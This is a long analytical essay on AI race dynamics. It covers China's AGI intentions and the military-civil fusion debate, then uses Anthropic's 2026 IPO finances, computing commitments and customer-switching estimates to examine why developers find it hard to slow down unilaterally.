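DeepSeek did more than any other company to convince Americans that the race was close. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded it in 2023, and in January 2025 it released R1, a model that came much closer to American systems than most observers expected. R1 surprised Beijing too. According to Graylin, neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's work before then. Its later V4 model remains behind the frontier but outperforms American open-source models, and DeepSeek reportedly trained it on Huawei chips, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026).

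By July 2026 DeepSeek was partly state-owned. Graylin and colleagues report that it has no conventional business model and that its valuation depends on its reputation as a national champion and on expected state support. This is the best case for treating a Chinese developer as an arm of the state. But the state bought its stake after DeepSeek's breakthrough. DeepSeek also plans to keep releasing open-weight models, which would be unusual for a weapons programme because anyone, including its American rivals, can download and run them.

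Most other Chinese developers behave like companies struggling to survive. Customers in China pay little for chatbots or text models, so developers look abroad for growth and compete on price. Graylin says the Chinese models released around Lunar New Year 2026 cost about a tenth as much to use as leading American ones. MiniMax earns roughly 70% of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad. Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own machines. Moonshot's Kimi competes with MiniMax, Zhipu and DeepSeek for users of chatbots and AI agents.

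Releasing a model for free can serve the same commercial goals. Alibaba published its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its products. Alibaba has kept some models more closed. Heads of other laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that this was a business decision, and that no official had pressed them to stop publishing their own models.

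Investors matter in China as well. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Shanghai's STAR Market accepts companies that are not yet profitable. Central and local governments also want shares in start-ups. Firms that plan to expand abroad often resist, because a state shareholder can put off foreign customers. A company whose main purpose was to serve the state would have less reason to object.

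Several Chinese founders say they want AGI. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, called it a certainty in September 2025 and named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have voiced similar ambitions. At the Shanghai conference, however, Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally took AGI to mean a system "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. A founder can want to build such a system for money, science or fame, as many American founders do.

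### The evidence for a military purpose

The military chapters of the Five-Year Plan are more direct than its AI chapters. The planners promise to fast-track "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and to build an intelligent military system. They also want to make it easier for the armed forces to adopt frontier technology from civilian developers, a policy analysts usually call military-civil fusion. Under this policy, an AI model can have military uses even if the military didn't fund or request it.

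Purchasing records support this. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy used contracts published by the People's Liberation Army in 2020 to estimate that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. The estimate is old and leaves out secret contracts, so the true figure today could be several times higher. Even ten times the estimate would be about the same as the generous $17 billion total for American federal spending.

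In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year named DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek may have helped, but the PLA didn't need it to, because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers. The tenders show that the PLA wants to use good models once they exist, but not that it determines how fast DeepSeek builds them.

The Chinese government also treats AI staff and models as security matters. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. In July 2026, according to Graylin and colleagues, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering restricting exports of China's most advanced models. If it imposes the restrictions, the open releases that make a military race look unlikely may stop.

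A government might impose restrictions like these to protect a secret military programme, but it might also do so to stop foreigners from hiring its best engineers or copying its best products. Washington's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a government can closely guard a technology even if it didn't direct its development.

### Could the real plan be secret?

China's published plans might leave out its most important military aims. In 2021, researchers found in satellite photographs that China was building about 120 missile silos it had never announced near Yumen, in the north-west of the country. The State Council addressed the AI+ Initiative to provincial governments and civilian ministries, so the fact that it doesn't mention weapons is weak evidence of what China's generals want.

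A secret AGI programme would be harder to run than a secret missile silo field. It would need a huge number of advanced chips, and China is short of them. The PLA could hardly train its most sensitive models on rented machines abroad. It could take over Huawei clusters at home, but the companies that rely on them would notice. Transformer reports no concerted government move to centralise computing power. The Five-Year Plan does include nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing. This seems intended to reduce waste, but it could make such a takeover easier later.

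China's behaviour towards the United States is also hard to reconcile with a belief that whoever comes second will be at the winner's mercy. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked at a Washington event why AI had not destabilised relations more. Krejsa suggested that if Xi Jinping believed what some American laboratories say about AI, Xi would find even a slim American lead nearly intolerable. AEI's explanation is that Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading AI through the economy soon than about AGI.

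Another possible explanation is that Beijing trusts its nuclear weapons. The first promise in the Five-Year Plan's chapter on combat capabilities is to strengthen "strategic deterrence forces", ahead of anything about AI. Chinese planners might share Fearon's view, or they might want more warheads for other reasons.

### Sceptics and believers

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, among the best-known sceptics, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now, and that the AI+ Initiative fits this habit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agrees about the government. He told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming to achieve AGI (Chan, 2026). He describes Chinese developers as racing towards efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines instead.

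Chan attributes this partly to government policy and partly to constraints on the industry. Those constraints can ease, which weakens the sceptics' case as a guide to the future. A developer that lacks the chips to commit everything to giant training runs may do so once it has them.

Graylin rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. He expects rivals to copy any breakthrough, and he thinks Chinese laboratories compete with each other far more than they coordinate against the United States. But he accepts that the Chinese state can direct these laboratories when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. The state has already pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

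The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that the party pursues both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, because adoption brings growth and legitimacy while breakthroughs bring control over a vital technology. The best evidence is the government's institutional support for AGI research. The Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and the city adopted measures in 2023 to pool computing and explore new paths to AGI. Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025. The same month, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to seize the initiative in AI.

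Jamestown's reading of the AI+ Initiative is less convincing. It treats the targets for devices and agents as a national benchmark for "applied AGI", a term the State Council did not use. It therefore counts AI phones as progress towards AGI, a standard so broad that almost any AI policy would meet it.

CSET also takes China's AGI ambitions seriously. Its researchers examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most dealt with routine applications, but a significant body of work concerned technologies that might lead to AGI. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* argues that the "first-mover advantage" in the 2017 plan implies an ever-widening lead, because AI may learn to build better versions of itself. The American strategic case uses the same reasoning. However, "first-mover advantage" is also an ordinary business term, and scientists can work towards AGI without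 a government crash programme.

*An anon asks the question*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, because it found no centralised push and no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon. The believer's best argument, in ChinaTalk's view, was that DeepSeek had changed the conversation. In 2026 the sceptics still seem right about the government, though less clearly so about the founders. DeepSeek's state shareholders and possible limits on model exports are reasons to hold that view tentatively.

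### What each reading implies

If Sheehan and Chan are right, accepting Fearon's argument would rid American officials of a fear they had little reason to hold, given China's plans, but it would change almost nothing for Chinese companies. Moonshot would still have to compete with DeepSeek for users, Zhipu would still answer to shareholders in Hong Kong, and Alibaba would still want cloud customers.

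If Jamestown is right, a secure deterrent would remove only one of Beijing's motives, because the party also wants AGI for industry, exports and its own legitimacy. Removing that motive would require Chinese planners to trust their own deterrent, and an American president's confidence in US submarines would not reassure them about China's.

American talk of a race may strengthen the case in China for moving fast. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when it came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, Transformer reports. Calmer American language might help them, but they would still have to persuade regulators who, as Graylin and colleagues found, worry mostly about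 politically sensitive content and rather little about losing control of advanced AI.

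## Do investors push AI companies to go faster?

Investors push AI companies to grow, and that pressure is hard to resist once a company has signed contracts it can pay for only by growing. The pressure doesn't depend on China's intentions, so it would remain even if the US government stopped fearing China. But investors have less control over frontier developers than over most companies. Founders hold most of the votes at several of them, and Anthropic has enough cash to operate for years without meeting its shareholders' expectations.

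Anthropic is the best company to study because it had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

### From a share price to a bill

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. That valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting employees' stock options and similar promises, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year. If it kept 20% of that as operating profit, the higher valuation would be about 110 times a year's profit. Paying that much makes sense only if buyers expect the profit to grow enormously.

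The investment bank Oppenheimer forecasts that Anthropic will have revenue of $275.1 billion in 2028 with a margin above 20%, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket*. At that revenue and margin, the $83 share price would be about 27 times profit. Buyers at that price were paying mostly for revenue that Anthropic does not have yet.

Growth requires computing capacity, because a model uses chips every time it answers a customer. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion, or about $2.06 in revenue for every dollar of computing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. At that ratio, Oppenheimer's forecast would require about $133 billion of computing a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year. The requirement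 would fall if models became more efficient and rise if customers paid lower prices.

Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter, customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing fell to about $1.70. Anthropic will probably book more capacity in advance next time.

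Booking ahead means signing contracts with fixed payments. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so the commitments equal nearly 13 years of sales at that pace, according to Gulf Times' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026). Anthropic must make these payments even if its customers, who mostly pay for what they use, cut back. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic therefore warned investors that it could run short of cash and risk default if it grows more slowly than it expects.

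The thirteen-year figure overstates the burden, because the same commitments equal about six years of sales at the third-quarter pace, and some of the contracts run for up to 20 years. A better measure is the bill for all of Anthropic's contracts in the year to September 2027, which is about $70 billion according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, and it excludes staff pay. Anthropic can pay the bill from cash, but it cannot keep doing so indefinitely unless it grows.

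### Why the totals differ

Newspapers have reported totals for these commitments that range from $417 billion to about $900 billion. Most of the gap comes from counting different contracts.

In September 2026 Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus, which listed $518 billion in planned spending on Anthropic's AI buildout. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* breaks down the total by supplier. Anthropic expected to pay Broadcom $161.2 billion, Google $111.1 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31.4 billion. It also planned to spend up to $84.5 billion with xAI and over $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD.

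The first four contracts come to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total, and Anthropic must pay for them whether or not it uses the capacity. It could cancel most of the xAI deals with 90 days' notice. By October Google's share had risen to $114.5 billion, which brings the four firm contracts to $417.1 billion. The $417 billion figure almost certainly comes from this sum.

MarketWatch added potential spending to firm commitments to get $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions against treating that total as a fixed liability.

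| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Firm commitments made since late 2025 | Gulf Times |
| $518 billion | Firm commitments in the September draft, plus the xAI and AMD deals | CNA |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
| Up to $807 billion | Firm commitments and potential spending | IBTimes UK |
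| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases at the end of September, payable up to 2045 | The Standard |

The $895.4 billion figure comes from Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November. Another filing that month listed $900.9 billion. The $895.4 billion includes $313.8 billion of purchase commitments, and nearly all the rest is leases. About half of the total is due before the end of 2030. It excludes a further $150–175 billion that Anthropic may pay under deals with no fixed amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

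### Losses on paper

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of that loss involved no spending, so its size is not good evidence that the company is desperate for growth.

Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so does the right to exchange, and accounting rules make the company record that increase as a loss. Because investors had come to value Anthropic more highly, losses of this kind made up $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year.

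The operating result is a better guide to the business because it excludes these revaluations. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' donations, which also cost no cash at the time. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after buying expensive short-term capacity. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion. Its present business roughly pays for itself, so the pressure to grow comes from future bills.

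### If growth stopped

By a rough calculation, Anthropic could meet its commitments through the end of 2030 even if its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year. It would take in about $288 billion over that time and owe $447.5 billion on those commitments, a gap of roughly $160 billion. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sales in November brought in about $118 billion more. After covering the gap, it would have about $90 billion left, or $21 billion a year for everything other than computing, which is about what it spends on those things now.

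Anthropic could therefore survive four years without growth. It would enter 2031 with almost no cash and nearly $450 billion still to pay, and its shareholders would have lost a great deal of money. This also assumes steady revenue, which is optimistic because customers might leave for better models if Anthropic alone slowed down.

Some of its financing would also cost more. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can use up to $42 billion of convertible notes to pay Broadcom for leased equipment, at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes convert into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full amount, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. Conversion would give the holder almost $118 in shares for every $100 of debt, at the expense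 of other shareholders.

That clause is the most direct evidence that financiers punish slow growth, because it writes the penalty into a contract. But the condition concerns revenue, and Anthropic has disclosed no computing contract that requires it to train a more capable model by a certain date. It could use the same chips to serve more customers with its existing models, though whether customers would keep buying those models depends on what rival companies offer.

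### Investors who sell chips

Suppliers that own shares in Anthropic gain when it buys from them as well as when its share price rises. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, $20 billion of it tied to milestones, in return for Anthropic's ten-year commitment to Amazon's cloud business. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix invested in May, and Anthropic said the relationships would help it add computing capacity.

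Suppliers that own shares in an AI company also report higher profits when its valuation rises. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that Amazon made a $9.5 billion pretax gain on its Anthropic stake in the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet reported $10.7 billion in investment gains that quarter, partly because of Anthropic. If Anthropic slowed down, these companies could lose both orders and investment gains.

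But they have little direct control. Anthropic issues non-voting shares mainly to its strategic business partners, so a supplier must influence the company through prices, financing terms and access to chips. Anthropic told investors that the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft could differ from its own because all three also build rival models. If Anthropic slowed down, Google's AI researchers might benefit, but Google might sell less computing.

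### The other developers

Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI with advertising revenue, so they depend less on what investors think of their AI products. But both are seeking new capital to build data centres, according to Gulf Times, so they still have to care about investors' opinions.

SpaceX builds its own models through xAI and also rents computers to Anthropic. In its May 2026 share-sale filing, SpaceX disclosed a contract under which Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until 2029, with either side free to leave at 90 days' notice. The companies later expanded the arrangement to about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. SpaceX would gain if Anthropic fell behind xAI, but it would lose an important customer if Anthropic stopped growing.

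OpenAI filed a prospectus confidentially in June 2026, so outsiders know much less about its finances. It had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, wanted to triple that in 2026, and was still losing money in June, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. On 3 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year at its late-November pace, almost 20% below its target for the quarter. Axios had put the figure near $70 billion in September, so one report may be wrong, or the two may count revenue differently.

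### Who can refuse

Shareholders usually press a company by voting out its directors, but at Anthropic the co-founders' majority and the trust's power over the board prevent this. A critical Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), objects that public shareholders must have faith in the founders. The founders can ignore shareholders' demands for caution as well as their demands for speed. The trust is a limited check on the founders because, according to Mowshowitz, they and the employees together can overrule it.

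Founders have similar power at other companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet. Musk held a majority at SpaceX before it listed. No founder controls Microsoft or Amazon in this way. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of its operating company.

Company law also leaves directors considerable freedom. Under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, Anthropic's directors meet their duty to balance competing interests if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the public, can sue to enforce that duty, so the law allows Anthropic to slow down for safety but doesn't force it to. Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion over strategy, because courts rarely second-guess a business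 decision made in good faith. The claim that shareholders' rights legally compel a company to race is therefore weak, even for an ordinary company like Microsoft.

Anthropic's share price can influence its founders without any vote by investors. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A 10% fall in the share price would cost them about $15 billion. They must also keep their researchers, whom Anthropic pays partly in shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, but most of their wealth still depends on the later price. If the price fell for long enough, some might leave for a faster-growing rival.

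### What investors did in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. If investors wanted speed above all, Anthropic's expected value should then have fallen. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded yet, so the only evidence is the valuations investors discussed privately.

Shareholders were discussing a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic in mid-August and still were in early October, about three weeks after Amodei's call. Some then lowered their estimates to $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, and by mid-November expectations were around $1.3 trillion. Gulf Times attributes the decline to slower sales growth, which had dropped from 145% to 45% on a quarterly basis. Investors seem to have reacted much more to disappointing revenue than to Amodei's essay. They may also have doubted that a slowdown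 would happen, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

The listing went ahead on 19 November. Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, but strong demand raised the price to $83. The sale brought in $81.3 billion, and $93.5 billion after the banks running it used their option to buy more shares, making it the largest on record. That day Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and release of models and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. Buyers were evidently willing to own a company whose chief executive had asked for a slowdown, though some may only have wanted a stake in a famous AI company.

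Five days later the shares fell to $77.90. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) describes a wider fall in technology shares and worries about interest rates and spending on computing. The German investor article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports that the price closed at a record $121.04 on 3 December. Nobody learned enough about Anthropic's research in nine days to justify a 55% increase, so single price movements are weak evidence of what investors think about the pace of AI development. A low share price also makes selling more shares less attractive, but Anthropic keeps the money it has already raised from its listing.

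The news that evening of OpenAI's revenue shortfall is better evidence that investors punish companies for falling behind. The Wall Street Journal blamed the shortfall on a lukewarm reception for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 5% in overnight trading, and Anthropic's fell about 3%. Investors treated one developer's unpopular model as bad news for the whole industry, so a deliberate pause might also frighten them if they expected it to reduce sales.

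### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 could mean that a developer can put safety ahead of its investors. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman called the year an "ill-advised moment" for a listing and said the company had work to do on safety and with governments. Fortune's later headline for the story said markets were not the reason (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

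The timing casts doubt on Altman's explanation, given in September, that OpenAI was delaying its listing for safety reasons. In June The New York Times reported that the company was already leaning towards 2027, mainly because Altman insisted on a valuation of $1 trillion when its last private valuation was $730 billion. Advisers told him that he could wait or accept less, and pointed to SpaceX, whose shares had dropped from $202 to $153 within weeks of its listing. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027.

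He may have meant it, since new dangers can strengthen an earlier decision. But Amodei had much the same concerns that month and still took Anthropic public, as Business Today's *2026 public debut* notes, so price and market conditions explain the delay better than safety concerns do.

OpenAI could afford to delay its IPO because it had raised $122 billion in March. When it announced its confidential IPO filing in June, it also said there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. The company evidently expected public shareholders to limit its choices. It would still have investors to consider as a private company. When news of the likely delay came out in June, shares in SoftBank, one of its largest backers, fell 13% in a day.

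### Would slowing down save money?

Investors do not always want companies to spend more. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager, thinks the market may be moving from an early phase of buying "compute at any cost" to judging companies by what they get from that compute (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The Korea Times also reported that investors worried future returns would not justify the industry's spending and debt.

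Slower frontier development could help with both. Developers would pay for fewer large training runs, and each model would have longer to earn back its cost before a better one replaced it. Companies might also cut prices less often. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. In 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 20%, and OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80%.

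A company that had already signed its contracts would save little at first by slowing down. Anthropic owed about 80% of the $518 billion in its September draft regardless of use, so a slowdown would mainly save money on contracts it had not yet signed. The main exception is the xAI deals, which cost $3.1 billion a month. If the expanded agreements kept the 90-day notice term, Anthropic could end them by paying about $9 billion over the notice period.

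Cheaper rivals are a bigger problem for the argument. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. If the leading American companies stopped improving their models for a year, Moonshot might match them well before the year ended and undercut their prices. Some open-weight developers train their models on the leaders' outputs, so they might then stall without better models to copy, but the leaders would already have lost their advantage.

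Customers pay for that advantage. At Vercel, a platform that lets software developers choose between AI models, open models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the money spent there. A slower pace would protect that income only if the developers of open models slowed down too.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Record IPO Pop Has Vanished* quotes market analyst Fiona Cincotta, who expects slower data-centre construction to delay Anthropic's development and so reduce its revenue and valuation. She is describing one company getting less computing power. If every developer slowed down, none would lose customers to a faster rival, and all could spend less on the next generation of models.

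Some investors own shares in most of the big AI companies and might prefer a slowdown. The analytics firm Intropic estimates that index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of 2026. A fund that also holds Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta gains little when one of them takes customers from another, so it could benefit if they all spent less on competing. But the same fund probably owns Nvidia and Broadcom too, and their profits depend on the spending that a slowdown would cut.

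## Why does a company not slow down alone?

A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that keep going, while most of the benefit of its caution goes to other people. Many of its closest rivals are other American companies, so this pressure does not depend on fear of China. How strong the pressure is depends on how many customers would leave during a delay, and nobody has good data on that. A company as rich as Anthropic could probably withstand one delay of a few months, but falling behind with every new model would do it far more harm.

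### How rivals punish a delay

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave without breaking a contract. In the first half of 2026, 83% of its revenue came from usage, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Many customers can cut their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) note in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of first-half revenue, according to Lorica's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those marketplaces also sell rival models, so a customer can often switch without finding a new supplier.

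Some customers would find it harder to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, puts the share of enterprise coding held by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at 54%. Businesses have built it into their compliance procedures and the automated systems that test and release their software. PitchBook expects a lead in test scores to lose half its value in six to twelve months, and the cost of switching to last longer. Customers would therefore probably leave slowly, but a business can keep Claude Code for existing work and send new work to a rival. Under usage-based billing, Anthropic's revenue would suffer even if no one cancelled.

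Prices are harder to maintain. Morningstar estimates that they have fallen 97% since the end of 2024, which is about 14% a month at a steady rate. At that pace, they fall by more than a third in three months. A developer with nothing new to sell must then either cut its price or charge more than rivals for similar performance. New models can also do the same work more efficiently. The Irish Times reports that one of Anthropic's latest models completed tasks 40% more cheaply than its predecessor, so holding back such a model leaves customers paying more per task.

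A company that stops building the most capable systems may also lose researchers who want to work on them. Anthropic told investors that it might fail to retain key employees, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But speed can also drive people out. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported that month.

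Even talking about a slowdown can make customers nervous. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that some start-up customers reacted this way to the two companies' pledges in September. A start-up that has designed its product around the next model presumably wants to know when that model will arrive.

### How fast the lead changes hands

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no rival clearly matched it for about a year. Leads are now much shorter. Hürriyet Daily News reports that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By 29 September, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led both by five points.

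The lead changes hands quickly, so a company that delays may lose it to a rival within weeks. But a delay is less dangerous than the strategic case for racing implies, because the company can win the lead back with its next model, at least until automated research makes leads grow.

Open-weight models are a more persistent threat. Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the leading models by about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025. Its current estimate is four months, but it used different methods, so the small increase may mean nothing. If a leading developer stopped for three months and the open-weight developers did not, its lead over them would shrink from four months to one.

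If only one company stopped, open-weight developers that learn from the leaders' outputs could keep advancing by copying its rivals' newer models. Anthropic warned investors that customers might move to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

### A three-month delay in dollars

Anthropic says a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. It also told investors that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter, which Lorica identifies as July to September 2026. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.96 billion, so those models earned more than $13.5 billion.

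If Anthropic had released nothing new for three months while OpenAI and Google kept releasing models, then as a first estimate the whole $13.6 billion would have been at risk, because the customers it came from have shown that they want recent models. The loss would have been that sum multiplied by the share that customers moved to a rival for the quarter.

| Share that switches | Revenue lost in the quarter | Share of all revenue |
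|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.7 billion | 4% |
| 10% | $1.4 billion | 8% |
| 25% | $3.4 billion | 20% |
| 50% | $6.8 billion | 40% |

At 10%, the loss is about equal to the operating profit Anthropic would have made that quarter without its charge for matching employees' donations. Its costs would hardly fall, because it has already committed to pay for most of its computing capacity. If customers left gradually over the three months, the loss would be about half as large. If they stayed away for a year, it would be about four times as large, or $5.4 billion at 10%.

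The 80% figure does not measure how much revenue depends on new releases, because a new model takes some of its sales from the same company's older models. If a developer earns $100 from an old model, and customers who were spending $80 of that move to a new model and spend the same amount, the new model brings in 80% of the developer's revenue but has added nothing to it. Some new models are also fairly small revisions. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached Fable 5.2 by November.

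Revenue growth gives another estimate of the cost. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If new models caused all of that growth, a quarter without them would have cost the company $5.4 billion even if it had kept every existing customer. The true figure is probably lower, since many businesses were only beginning to use Claude and would have spent more on it anyway. Losing existing customers would add to the cost.

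Anthropic's third quarter is also a rough test of how quickly customers leave when a company's models fall behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models slipped relative to the competition. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, calculated that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, according to The Irish Times. Summer holidays may explain part of this, and Astra only came out in September. But revenue was still growing after several months of complaints, so the higher switching rates in the table seem unlikely after a single three-month delay.

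### If every leading developer waited

In a coordinated slowdown, OpenAI, Google and the other leading developers would also wait three months. None of them would have a newer model to offer Claude's customers, so the main reason to switch would disappear. Anthropic could still lose customers to developers outside the agreement, such as Moonshot. If a fifth of the customers who would have left if Anthropic had slowed down alone went to these outsiders, Anthropic's loss would drop from $1.4 billion to about $270 million at the 10% rate, and from $6.8 billion to $1.4 billion at the 50% rate. The one-fifth share is an assumption and could be too low, because only the outsiders would still be improving their models.

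In a shared delay, all the developers would also miss some growth, because customers will not pay for work that current models cannot do. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter growth depended on new models, such a delay would have reduced that quarter's revenue by about $2.7 billion. But OpenAI would not have received most of that money, and Anthropic could expect similar growth once it released the models.

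A shared delay is therefore much cheaper for each company than a solitary one, but companies could still have a reason to break an agreement to wait. Suppose that one of two equal developers gains $1.4 billion from the other if it carries on while the other waits. Suppose also that waiting saves a developer $0.5 billion in training costs, a figure chosen only for illustration. If both wait, each is $0.5 billion better off than if both carry on. But if only one waits, the other gains $1.4 billion by carrying on, more than the $0.5 billion it would save by waiting too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by carrying on whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both waited.

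If each developer instead values the added safety of a shared delay at more than $0.9 billion, each would rather wait with the other than take its customers, and would do so if convinced that the other would wait too. Executives who call for a joint slowdown are claiming to have this preference, but their rivals cannot easily tell whether to believe them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy for handling dangerous models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the company would test its models for abilities such as helping novices make biological weapons, and would not release a risky model until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic also promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic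 Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, calls this pause commitment the only part of the policy that really bound the company.

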